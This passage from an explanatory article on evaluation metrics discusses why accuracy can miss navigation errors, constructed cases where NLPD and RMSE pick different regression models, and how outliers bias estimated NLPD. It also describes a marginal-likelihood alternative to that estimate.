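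Accuracy may not have shown this because a prediction counts as correct whenever the right image is the closest candidate, however large the error. Navigation results were more sensitive. The examples raised the share of successful trips by up to 45.9 percentage points at intermediate compute, but by only 26.6 at the largest budget. The decline remained when Yan, Dong and colleagues gave the planner exact distances to the goal, so a poor planner was not the only cause. Planning uses several predictions in a row, so small errors can build up.

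In a second environment, KeyDoor, the accuracy gain from examples grew by 75.7 points as compute increased, and test error generally fell too. Both environments are small and artificial, and each selected model had only one training run per budget.

### Regression: better NLPD, worse squared error

For a measurement such as a temperature or a price, the natural counterpart of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between the forecast and the true value. Deshpande and colleagues constructed two cases in which the best model by NLPD differs from the best model by RMSE.

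The first example fits Gaussian processes to a noisy sine wave. One model followed the wave closely, with an RMSE of 0.355, but the researchers fixed its noise variance at 1.6, when the true value was 0.1. The other missed the wave and predicted a roughly flat line, with an RMSE of 0.737, but its uncertainty estimates were realistic. The flat line had the better NLPD because a normal forecast with a variance of 1.6 has an NLPD of at least 1.15 nats, even if every prediction is exactly right. A normal forecast with an RMSE of 0.737 and a variance equal to its mean squared error scores 1.11.

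Correcting the noise setting would fix the first case but not the second, where every free parameter was fitted to 100,000 data points. The data follow a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

| Model | Line | Noise | NLPD (nats) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct | Normal (wrong) | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Second | Starts 0.45 too high | Laplace (correct) | 1.389 | 1.025 |

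With 395,000 test points, neither difference is due to chance. A model with the right line and the right noise would score about 1.347 nats, so the wrong noise adds 0.07 nats and the wrong line adds 0.04. NLPD depends on the whole predictive distribution, while RMSE depends only on its mean. The first model is therefore better for someone who needs the best single forecast, and the second for someone who needs the odds of various errors.

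A lower NLPD can lead to a wrong scientific conclusion. Deshpande and colleagues estimated the slope of a line whose true value was 1, using a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. Exact Bayesian inference gave a 95 percent interval of 0.63 to 1.07. A deliberately blurred approximation had a lower NLPD because its wider predictions covered the uneven noise, but its interval for the slope ran from −0.29 to 1.99. A researcher who chose by NLPD could not conclude that the slope was positive. Deshpande and colleagues advise stating the goal first, then choosing a score that measures it.

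### Outliers and estimated densities

The examples above assume that the NLPD is accurate. In Bayesian models, it is usually estimated from random draws of the parameters, and Gustafsson and Villani explain how outliers distort the estimate.

The estimated density is right on average, but its logarithm is not. Suppose the true density at an outlier is 0.001, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0018. The average estimate is correct. The negative logarithms are 8.52 and 6.32, however, which average 7.42 nats, while the true value is 6.91. The estimated NLPD is therefore too high by about half a nat on average. For an estimate p̂ of a density p, the expected excess is approximately

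$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2}.$$

An outlier makes this large because its true density p is tiny and because the estimate varies a lot between sets of parameter draws, since only a few extreme draws contribute anything to the average.

Gustafsson and Villani calculate the error for a normal model with known variance. By their formula, with 1,000 independent draws and parameters estimated from about ten observations, the NLPD of a point two standard deviations from the predicted mean is 0.0002 nats too high. The excess is 0.06 nats at eight standard deviations and about 1 nat at ten. The error shrinks with more data and grows with more dimensions. It also differs between models, so it can change which one appears best.

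Their alternative avoids estimating the density of each point separately. The total log predictive density of the test data equals the log probability of all the data minus that of the training data:

$$\ln p(y_{\text{test}}\mid y_{\text{train}}) = \ln p(y_{\text{all}}) - \ln p(y_{\text{train}}).$$

Each term on the right is a marginal likelihood, the probability of a dataset averaged over the prior. Established methods can often estimate it accurately, and the result is then far less sensitive to outliers. The approach works only for models whose marginal likelihoods can be estimated accurately.
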